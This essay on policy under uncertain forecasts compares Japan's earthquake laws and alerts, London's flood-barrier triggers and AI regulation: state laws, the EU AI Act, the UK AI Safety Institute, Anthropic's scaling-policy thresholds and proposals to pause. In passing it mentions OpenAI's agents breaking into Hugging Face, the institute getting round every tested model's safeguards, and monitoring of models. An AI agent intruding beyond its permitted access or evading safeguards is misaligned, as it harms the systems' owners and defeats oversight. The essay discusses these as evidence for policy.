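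The attention paid to Tokai led people elsewhere to underestimate their own earthquake risk. GovTech quotes a Shizuoka official who visited Hokkaido, in northern Japan, in 1983. People there asked whether the official could survive the coming earthquake, and said goodbye as if to a soldier leaving for war. Hokkaido had a deadly earthquake in 2018. Before then, it and Kumamoto had both advertised their low earthquake risk to attract businesses, according to Keiichi Ozawa's series in The Japan Times (2020).

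The law did have lasting benefits. In 1980 parliament passed a companion law that increased subsidies for strengthening schools, hospitals and other public buildings in the region and for making evacuation routes safer. Stronger schools protect children whether or not anyone predicts the earthquake, and fear that it would come soon helped secure the money for them. Officials and residents also held a large drill every year, but its benefits were more mixed because it often began with an official warning, which may have taught people to expect a warning before a real earthquake.

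In 2016 the government still planned to extend the law to the whole Nankai Trough, and an editorial in The Japan Times (2016) objected that the plan had no scientific basis. In August 2017 a government committee concluded that the time, place and size of an earthquake were difficult to predict with high certainty (Kamaya, 2019, *New Information which will be issued for coming Nankai Trough Earthquake*). The Meteorological Agency stopped issuing Tokai information that November, but the 1978 law was still in force when Geller spoke in 2019.

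### Two probabilities for one earthquake

Japan also publishes the probability of a magnitude 8 to 9 earthquake along the whole Nankai Trough within thirty years. In 2013 the official figure was 60–70%, and by January 2025 it had risen to about 80%. That September the government's Earthquake Research Committee replaced it with two ranges, "60–90% or higher" and "20–50%". *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), published by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), says this was the first time the committee had given two probabilities for one earthquake.

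The ranges differ because only the higher one uses old measurements of how far the port of Murotsu, on the island of Shikoku, rose in the earthquakes of 1707, 1854 and 1946. It assumes that the more the ground rose in the last earthquake, the longer the wait until the next one. The lower range uses only the dates of past earthquakes, as the committee does for other regions. The two ranges come from separate models, so they should not be merged into "20–90%".

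Seismologists had wanted to publish a lower figure much earlier. At meetings in 2012 and 2013, whose minutes Ozawa obtained, they pointed out that the usual method gave only about 20%. Officials offered several ways to present both figures, and many committee members favoured this at first. Others worried that a low figure would confuse the public or make it harder to get money for disaster prevention, and one said that securing the budget had to come first. The committee left the 20% out of its summary and mentioned it only near the end of the report. Ozawa and two scientists later re-examined the port measurements in *Reexamination of Uplift at the Murotsu Port based on the Kubono Documents* (Hashimoto, Ozawa and Kano, 2023).

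The committee now says that it can't tell which model is better, but prefers to emphasise the higher range on the principle that people should act when in doubt. That principle can justify taking precautions when the probability is low, but not reporting a higher probability. Emphasising the higher range also makes little difference, because the committee says that both ranges fall in its highest danger class, which covers any earthquake with a probability of 26% or more. The panel's chairman, Naoshi Hirata, was more candid about the date in *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (Jiji Press, 2025), where he said that the earthquake might come within a year or take more than thirty.

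High probabilities have not led to enough preparation either. The government had aimed to cut expected deaths by 80%, but JST reports a reduction of almost 10%. In July 2025 ministers set the same goal for the next ten years, starting from a worst case of 298,000 deaths.

### A week of caution

Since 2017 Japan has had a system that tells people when a great earthquake has become more likely, without predicting one. It now has two levels of alert, a warning and a milder advisory. According to the Cabinet Office's *Preparedness for Nankai Trough Major Earthquakes*, the government issues a warning if an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more ruptures part of the trough, because another part may follow. In 1854 the second earthquake came about 32 hours after the first, and in the 1940s it came two years later. An earthquake of about magnitude 7, or unusual slow movement of the plates, leads to an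 advisory.

| Situation | Chance of a great earthquake within a week | What the government asks people to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | About 0.1% | Keep up everyday preparations |
| Advisory after a magnitude 7 earthquake | About 0.4% | Carry on with daily life, but check supplies and escape routes |
| Warning after a magnitude 8 earthquake | About 7% | Leave coastal areas where there would be no time to escape a tsunami |

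The 7% comes from a count of past earthquakes. Of 103 earthquakes of about magnitude 8, seven had another of similar size nearby within a week and seventeen within three years, so a one-week alert would have covered fewer than half of the seventeen. Seismologists can't say when the danger has passed, so officials chose a week partly because of how long residents would tolerate restrictions. A fixed period does let people know in advance when the alert will end. *Study on the Basic Framework of the Operation of the Nankai Trough* (Ohtani and Tanihara, 2023) emphasises that choosing a week was a policy decision and not a scientific one.

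The government issued its first advisory on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off the southern island of Kyushu. Fortune (2024) reported that the prime minister cancelled a trip to Central Asia, bullet trains slowed down, and some factories paused production. At least 9,400 people cancelled hotel bookings in Kochi Prefecture during the summer holidays, at a cost of about 140 million yen (nearly $1 million), according to a hotel union quoted in NDTV's *Japan Megaquake Alert Triggers Mass Hotel Cancellations, Disrupts Tourism*. The advisory ended after a week without unusual seismic activity.

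Much of this disruption came from people who overestimated the danger. During that week, researchers at the University of Tokyo found that 30% of people in the affected regions expected a large earthquake, although the official chance was about 0.4%. In July 2025 the government said it would expand its guidelines because regions had been unsure how to respond, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government to revise Nankai Trough quake guidelines to prevent confusion* (2025).

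Ohtani and Hayashi, in *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information*, surveyed 2,800 people in seven affected prefectures soon after the advisory ended and compared their answers with a 2023 survey. A quarter had done nothing. Only about 5% had secured their furniture or slept in a safer part of the house, although both are easy and the government recommends them. The share of people with stored drinking water had risen from 53% to 65%, but the January 2024 Noto Peninsula earthquake may explain some of that increase.

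People also said they would take fewer precautions at the next alert than respondents in 2023 had said they would. Each question stated the chance of an earthquake, so the fall can't just mean that people now understood how small the risk was. But these answers are a poor guide to behaviour. In 2023 nearly 60% said they would check their emergency bags if the chance was 80%, but only about a quarter actually checked them in 2024, when the chance was much lower. More than 70% still wanted the government to issue such advisories.

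By contrast, the system issued no alert when a strong earthquake injured 24 people in and near Aichi Prefecture on 8 November 2026. News On Japan's *Major Earthquake Could Strike Japan at Any Time* reports that experts met and found no sign that a great Nankai earthquake had become more likely. Hirata asked people to keep preparing anyway. Under the 1978 law, an unsure committee would have had to choose between saying nothing and closing the country's main railway.

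### California tries twice

American lawmakers have faced a similar choice between early and better-informed rules for AI. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to prepare safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors every year. Supporters wanted these duties in place before AI could help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress opposed the bill. Clark saw this fight as a preview of later backlash.

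Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it covered models according to their size and cost, although a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. Rules tied to present technology have this problem, since a threshold based on computing power becomes less useful as companies learn to build more capable models with less of it. But legislators had debated and amended the bill for about seven months, so haste was probably a smaller problem than the bill's design and the strength of the opposition.

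Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and a year to the day after the veto he signed a narrower law, SB 53. New York and Illinois followed.

| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
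| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits |

SB 53 still uses a computing threshold, but it requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes. Japan's 1978 law would have benefited from a similar requirement.

Some of these lead times are longer than the shortest forecasts. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, companies in all three states will already have to follow the publishing and reporting rules, but the Illinois audits will come too late. If transformative AI arrives in 2038, Ord's median, auditors will have had ten years of practice. Starting the audits sooner would help in the first case only if there are enough qualified auditors, and they take time to train.

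The veto therefore delayed annual audits. Under SB 1047, they would have started in January 2026, two years before the ones in Illinois. No disaster on the scale the bill addressed happened in 2025, so the first year without it seems to have done little harm, although nobody could have been sure of that in 2024. Auditors might still have found smaller failures in the two years before the Illinois audits. On the other hand, California got a law that met much less opposition and gave other states a model. People who said in 2024 that the chance to regulate would soon be gone were wrong about California, but a different governor or weaker public interest in AI could have proved them right.

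### Europe's missing standards

Slow lawmaking can also produce outdated rules. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years, from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. The first draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

The original timetable introduced the duties in stages:

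- **February 2025:** bans on a few uses of AI, such as scoring people by their social behaviour.
- **August 2025:** duties for developers of general-purpose models.
- **August 2026:** most rules for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing whom to hire.
- **August 2027:** rules for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

Companies were supposed to follow detailed technical standards for high-risk uses, but the organisations writing them missed their 2025 deadline. Some countries were also late in choosing the authorities to enforce the rules. Dozens of large European companies, including Airbus, asked for a two-year pause. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until the standards and other guidance were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest. For AI in regulated products, the latest date would be August 2028.

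Legislators had allowed two years for work that took longer, which gave companies that disliked the rules a good argument for postponing them. How much the delay matters depends on the harm. Someone rejected by a biased hiring system in 2027 loses protection whether or not advanced AI has arrived. The high-risk rules would do little about an AI system that tries to seize control, so their delay matters much less to people who fear that most.

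### An institute in seven months

Britain acted faster by building expertise before writing rules. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced AI models. That November, during an international summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate something it did not yet fully understand.

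The government had very few specialists in advanced AI at the start, so the taskforce recruited researchers from companies and universities. By May 2024 the institute had released Inspect, free software that other organisations could use to test AI models. Later that year the institute and its new American counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. In late 2025 the institute reported that its researchers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had tested, although some systems had become much harder to break.

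This is good evidence that a body set up in a hurry can do useful work. Its skills would be valuable whether advanced AI arrived in 2027 or 2040, and it could change its tests as the technology changed without asking parliament for a new law. It survived a change of government in 2024, and in 2025 it became the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security.

But the institute moved so quickly partly because it had no power to compel anyone. Companies gave it access voluntarily, and it could not stop them from releasing a model that failed its tests. If advanced AI had arrived in 2024, Britain would have had a better understanding of the danger but no legal power to act on the institute's findings.

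### Imminence as a reason to race

People also use a near date to argue for fewer rules. They say that if AI will soon give one country a decisive advantage, any rule that slows that country's companies could hand the advantage to a rival. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI companies from a patchwork of state laws, arguing that such laws could weaken America's lead over China. But that January, Amodei had used similar dates to argue for tighter limits on chip exports, which would slow China.

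Even if advanced AI is near, the case for racing holds only if the rules in question would slow a country's companies enough to matter, and if the winner would keep its lead and could control what it built. A year's ban on training new models might decide a race between countries, but an incident report that takes an engineer a day is unlikely to. Someone who doubts that the winner could control its AI will think a near date makes rules more urgent.

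In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei objected that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years. On that view, the ban would have blocked state rules throughout the period when people most needed them, with no federal rules to replace them. Supporters of the ban who also expected such change within two years would have had to explain why they wanted it to last ten. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

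The rolling assumption makes the case for racing permanent. If the decisive moment is always two years away, there is always a reason to delay rules until after it, and the companies' temporary exemption never ends. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that talk of AGI has this effect because it creates the impression that an opportunity is about to vanish and makes regulation look obsolete. His paper is a theoretical analysis of public statements, so it can't show how much this talk has influenced governments. The three state laws suggest that this influence has limits.

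Still, he is right to ask who chooses the date. Clark thinks people are right to look to him and the leading AI companies for answers about how to act if AI arrives soon, and he wants the companies to discuss the trade-offs more openly. Their staff know things that outsiders don't, but the companies also gain from some of the policies that a near date seems to justify, such as public support for chip factories and power stations. A government can use the companies' evidence without adopting their date, as long as it also asks forecasters who have no financial stake in the answer.

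## Readiness and triggers that do not depend on one date

A government can take the early arrival of advanced AI seriously without adopting any particular date. It can maintain standing readiness, which is protection cheap enough to keep indefinitely, like the capital buffers that regulators require banks to hold. It can also agree on triggers, which are observations named in advance that set off an agreed action. For example, Neustadt and Fineberg thought officials in 1976 should have waited for a second outbreak before vaccinating anyone.

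Readiness makes triggers work better because it lets people respond faster. A town that already has an evacuation plan can wait for stronger evidence of a flood than a town that would have to write one first, so it will have fewer unnecessary evacuations.

### Safety methods for any date

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) say in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that they are highly uncertain when powerful AI will arrive but find 2030 plausible. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, meaning one the company could put in place quickly if it had to. They concentrate on safety methods that fit the way companies already train and run AI models, such as monitoring a model's behaviour and restricting what it can access. Other methods might give firmer theoretical guarantees, but nobody knows whether they would be ready in time.

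Being ready to respond quickly is different from believing that powerful AI is near. Someone who sees a 15% chance of powerful AI by 2030 and someone who sees a 60% chance could both want a monitoring system that works within a week of being needed. If 2030 passes without powerful AI, the system is still useful, and neither person has to predict a new date.

An anytime approach favours quick work. A company that each year considers only what it could use soon will never start on a training method that takes six years to develop, so the approach needs a separate budget for slow research.

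Forecasts can still help decide when to start preparing. To prevent misuse, Shah and colleagues would test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and add safeguards if it does. They would start preparing the safeguards earlier, based on forecasts of when models will have those capabilities. They call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma", because people have to prepare for severe harms before there is clear evidence that AI can cause them.

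They also assume that AI's abilities won't jump suddenly when computing power and research effort increase gradually. If this is wrong, a company could find nothing alarming in one model and serious dangers in the next. They accept that progress could still be fast. If AI speeds up its own development, they expect people to have very little time to notice problems, and they might hand more of the safety work to AI systems. They leave the new risks of superintelligence to later research.

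### How London decides when to build a flood barrier

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which Britain's Environment Agency published in 2012, is one of the best-known examples of planning with triggers. It protects more than a million people in and around London from tidal floods. The planners didn't know how fast the sea would rise, so they planned for about 90 centimetres by 2100 and also tested their options against an extreme rise in water levels of 2.7 metres. Building a barrier for the extreme case could waste billions of pounds, but a barrier built for 90 centimetres might be too low.

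Instead of choosing one forecast, they set out several sequences of works and the points at which someone would have to choose between them. The plan has all the parts that a trigger needs:

| Part | In the Thames plan |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Sea level, along with nine others, such as river flow and the condition of the flood walls |
| Threshold | The point at which the present defences would no longer give enough protection, minus the time needed to replace them |
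| Who measures it | The Environment Agency, which checks the indicators every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten |
| Action | Choose and build a long-term replacement, such as a new barrier further downstream |
| Time the action needs | About thirty years, from a decision by 2040 to a working defence by 2070 |
| Rule for standing down | If the water rises more slowly than expected, the agency can postpone the works |

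Thirty years is a realistic allowance for planning and building a flood barrier. The 1953 flood, which killed 307 people in England, led to the present Thames Barrier, which went into service almost thirty years later, in 1982.

Planners can work out when to act from three numbers:

**trigger level = dangerous level − rate of rise × time the action needs**

Suppose a city's sea defences would fail if the sea rose 60 centimetres above today's level, and replacing them takes thirty years. If the sea rises 6 millimetres a year, it will rise 18 centimetres during the work, so the city should start when it has risen 42 centimetres. At 15 millimetres a year, the city should start at 15 centimetres. At 20 millimetres a year, the trigger level is zero, and the city has to start today.

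In the meantime, the plan calls for cheaper steps that keep the options open, such as repairing walls and reserving land for future defences. Reserving land doesn't commit anyone to building a barrier, but if developers built houses there, the city might lose its best site.

The reviews can also move dates earlier. In 2023 the agency brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

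London's flood planners have some advantages over people who plan for AI. Water levels are easy to read from a tide gauge, are not driven by competition, and change by millimetres a year. The planners also know what counts as a flood, whereas AI researchers still disagree about which abilities would be dangerous.

### If a model can do this, then do that

The usual trigger in AI safety is the if-then commitment, which the researcher Holden Karnofsky described in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. A company promises that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they aren't. The promise doesn't depend on a date, so it applies equally well in 2027 and 2040. For example, if a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the company would have to block requests for such help and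 protect the model from theft.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, and that these policies have served as a foundation for the AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

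Under this policy, the company turned on stronger protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons. This was a sensible response to an uncertain measurement, and it was possible because the company had prepared the protections in advance.

Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers for governments too. They say officials should reconsider any plan that assumes advanced AI will arrive late if AI can complete several-week software projects by itself, or if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and achieved top scores on tests designed to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance,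 and people argue about what it means when AI reaches it.

A promise to reconsider is more flexible but easier to ignore. President Ford asked in July 1976 whether anything had changed, and carried on with mass vaccination anyway. One compromise is to make cheap, reversible actions such as more frequent testing automatic, and to require a decision on expensive ones by a set date.

### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

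Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would meet it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company would also meet the threshold if it came to "observe or expect" twice the normal rate of progress, as long as automated research could plausibly explain much of the increase.

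Twice the rate of progress means two years' progress in one year, which is a stronger condition than doubling researchers' productivity. If a normal year makes AI training nine times as effective overall, a year at twice the rate would make it 81 times as effective. The company has to compare the new rate with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to its research, so that an ordinary good year doesn't count.

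On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a company document from the day before said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the document was about a single model and the statement to investors was about where the company's research is heading.

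The Thames formula shows why a company should act on the progress it expects. Benchmark scores reveal an acceleration only after researchers have finished the work that caused it. Anthropic admitted in an investor document of 2 November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A company that waited for observed results would start preparing when it already needed to be ready.

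The drawback is that outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a measurement. Zinner points out that the company didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also withheld some of its forecasts from METR's public assessment, to avoid helping competitors.

Even the measurements were hard to interpret. In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. It thought the company could plausibly have crossed the threshold of 2 by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. The estimate is so uncertain that no important decision should depend on the difference between 1.97 and 2.

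Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to do ambitious security research, record all critical AI development work and have AI check the records for problems, examine its models' behaviour systematically, and publish the results for outside review. It had already launched the security projects by April, according to its log of policy updates. Starting early is good preparation, but it means the trigger changes less than its dramatic definition suggests. In November the company was still "evaluating the implications".

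### A wait after every new model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposes a trigger that does not require any estimate of acceleration. He outlines a law with five elements, one of which is a speed limit on AI that improves AI. After a company trained a much more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

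The indicator is a new model with significantly greater abilities, and the action is to bar its use in research on better AI. The restriction expires automatically unless the agency extends it. The rule will apply more often if such models arrive faster, so nobody has to predict when AI will become dangerous.

Anthropic says it will voluntarily try a 14-day version, which could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also put off the main training of its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns.

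The delays would be modest. The table gives median estimates from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
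|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

The waits don't add up to more because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay to one training run, without a halt to other research, gains only two or three days. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but both use the AI Futures Project's model, so they could share its mistakes. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year, while Amodei hoped in his September essay that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two".

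The 14-day wait may be more valuable as preparation for a longer one. Lifland welcomes the experiment partly because it gives a company practice. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to slow AI at some point, perhaps after a frightening incident. He thinks policymakers will adopt a flawed method if nobody has worked out how to do it by then. A tested rule with an adjustable number of days would give them a better option.

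### Evidence that arrives late or not at all

AI companies are best placed to see how much of their research AI is doing, but Sarma and colleagues warn that they may keep this quiet to avoid helping competitors, attracting regulators or damaging their reputations. They suggest that companies agree on common measurements, perhaps with the government's help. The Environment Agency can wait five years between checks because the sea changes slowly, but Sarma and colleagues think even yearly assessments would be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s.

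A trigger can discourage companies from looking for dangerous behaviour. If a company must stop development when its model does something dangerous in a test, it has a reason to run fewer tests that might reveal such behaviour, or to keep the model away from outside users. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) raises this problem with rules that block only dangerous releases. As a result, the public could know less about what AI can do. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees would help, provided that the company can't choose what they report.

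The evidence is also hard to judge. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model powerful enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to make disputed judgements while companies pressed them to approve, and a company might continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". He adds that the same process could stop development for too long.

### A promise that changed before the test came

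Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this with plans for itself and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. It argued that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

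This argument has some force, because a pause by one company does little if its rivals quickly take its place. GovAI concluded that, on balance, honesty about constraints was better than commitments Anthropic wouldn't keep, though it said the overall effect would depend on how the company and its competitors behaved. A personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if others didn't match them. It also accepts that readers could easily have thought the commitments were more binding than they were.

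A company has the strongest reason to change a promise to pause when pausing is expensive, which is also when the promise matters most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. The company would be under enormous pressure to change a trigger that required it to give up this plan.

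A law that applied to every company would remove part of this pressure, because a company that stopped would not lose customers to one that carried on. Anthropic has also promised to follow some of its industry recommendations if it is confident that the other relevant companies are doing the same. This is another if-then commitment. Its indicator is competitors' behaviour, which someone must be able to check.

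### When progress outruns the response

A trigger also fails if the danger arrives before people can finish responding. The Thames formula assumes that the sea rises by a steady amount each year. AI's abilities often grow by repeated doubling, so a planner has to set the trigger by halving the dangerous level once for each doubling that will occur during the response.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes dangerous when it can complete software tasks that take a person 2,000 hours, or about a year of work. Suppose also that people need twelve months to notice the trigger, agree on a response and carry it out.

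| Task length doubles every | Doublings during the response | Start when AI can complete tasks of |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 1,000 hours |
| 6 months | 2 | 500 hours |
| 4 months | 3 | 250 hours |
| 2 months | 6 | 31 hours |
| 1 month | 12 | half an hour |

In April 2026, AI could already complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time. If task length doubled every month and people needed twelve months to respond, the right moment to start would already have passed. If greater readiness cut the response time to four months, they could wait until AI could complete 125-hour tasks, even at that speed.

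Acceleration can also make a trigger come too late, even if it was right when people chose it. A planner who sees a doubling every four months will start her response at 250 hours. If the doubling time then falls to two months, AI will reach 2,000 hours six months later, when the response is only half finished. She therefore has to set the trigger using the fastest speed she considers likely during the response, not the speed in last month's data.

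This is the main reason very fast progress strengthens the case for acting before the trigger. Suppose that stopping causes a loss of 10, a catastrophe causes a loss of 100, and there is a 50% chance that AI becomes dangerous in the coming year. People who wait lose 10 if AI becomes dangerous and the trigger works, 100 if it becomes dangerous and the trigger fails, and nothing otherwise. With a 5% chance that the trigger fails, waiting has an expected loss of 7.25 and is better than stopping now. With a 50% chance, the expected loss is 27.5. The two choices have the same expected loss when the chance of failure is about 11%.

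If the chance of danger in the coming year is only 10%, waiting is better unless the trigger is certain to fail. So the case for stopping now depends on how near the danger is, how reliable the trigger is and how large the loss from stopping would be. Someone who puts that loss at 2 instead of 10 should stop now even at a 10% chance of danger, if the trigger has more than an 18% chance of failing.

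### The people who want to stop now

In their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues called it incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow AI development. They don't think companies are on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and they fear that China could steal the method for building one. Ideally, they would like an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano wants a pause to last until safety methods and security are much better.

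Westover compares waiting for a danger threshold to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. He also thinks a company's promise to stop later is hard to believe, whereas slowing down now shows the company is serious. A surprise pause at the last minute may leave governments no time to negotiate with each other.

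As a stopgap, Westover suggests that companies should not use any model from the past six months for AI research, or that governments should limit the computing power companies use for it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who doesn't know where the edge is and slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he should stop the car.

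Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes companies can build it safely. He says, however, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Leicht worries that a country might halt AI development and later have to resume it from a worse position.

Lifland agrees that China is a problem but draws a different conclusion. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead, so the United States needs an agreement with China. A pause would allow time for the talks and show that the United States was serious. This part of the dispute is mostly about whether China would agree and how to check that it complied. A better forecast of when advanced AI will arrive wouldn't settle those questions.

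They also disagree about how much harm stopping too soon would do. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) considers it tiny compared with the harm of stopping too late. She also doubts that people would forget to restart a technology with such large benefits, and compares the worry to that of a burning man who refuses water in case he can never get warm again. Her argument is strongest if the danger is close and severe, and weaker for someone who expects AI to save many lives soon and thinks the present risk is small.

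A pause can be justified without assuming that advanced AI is always close. Westover points to events that have already happened, including the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and embarrassing security failures. These would be reasons for caution even if superhuman AI were ten years away. But a pause that lasts "until AI is safe" needs a way to decide when that is, or officials may keep extending it, as they kept the American terrorism alert at orange. An expiry date, like those on the later terrorism alerts, would help. Lifland would end a pause if China were determined to race whatever the United States did, and would then have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.
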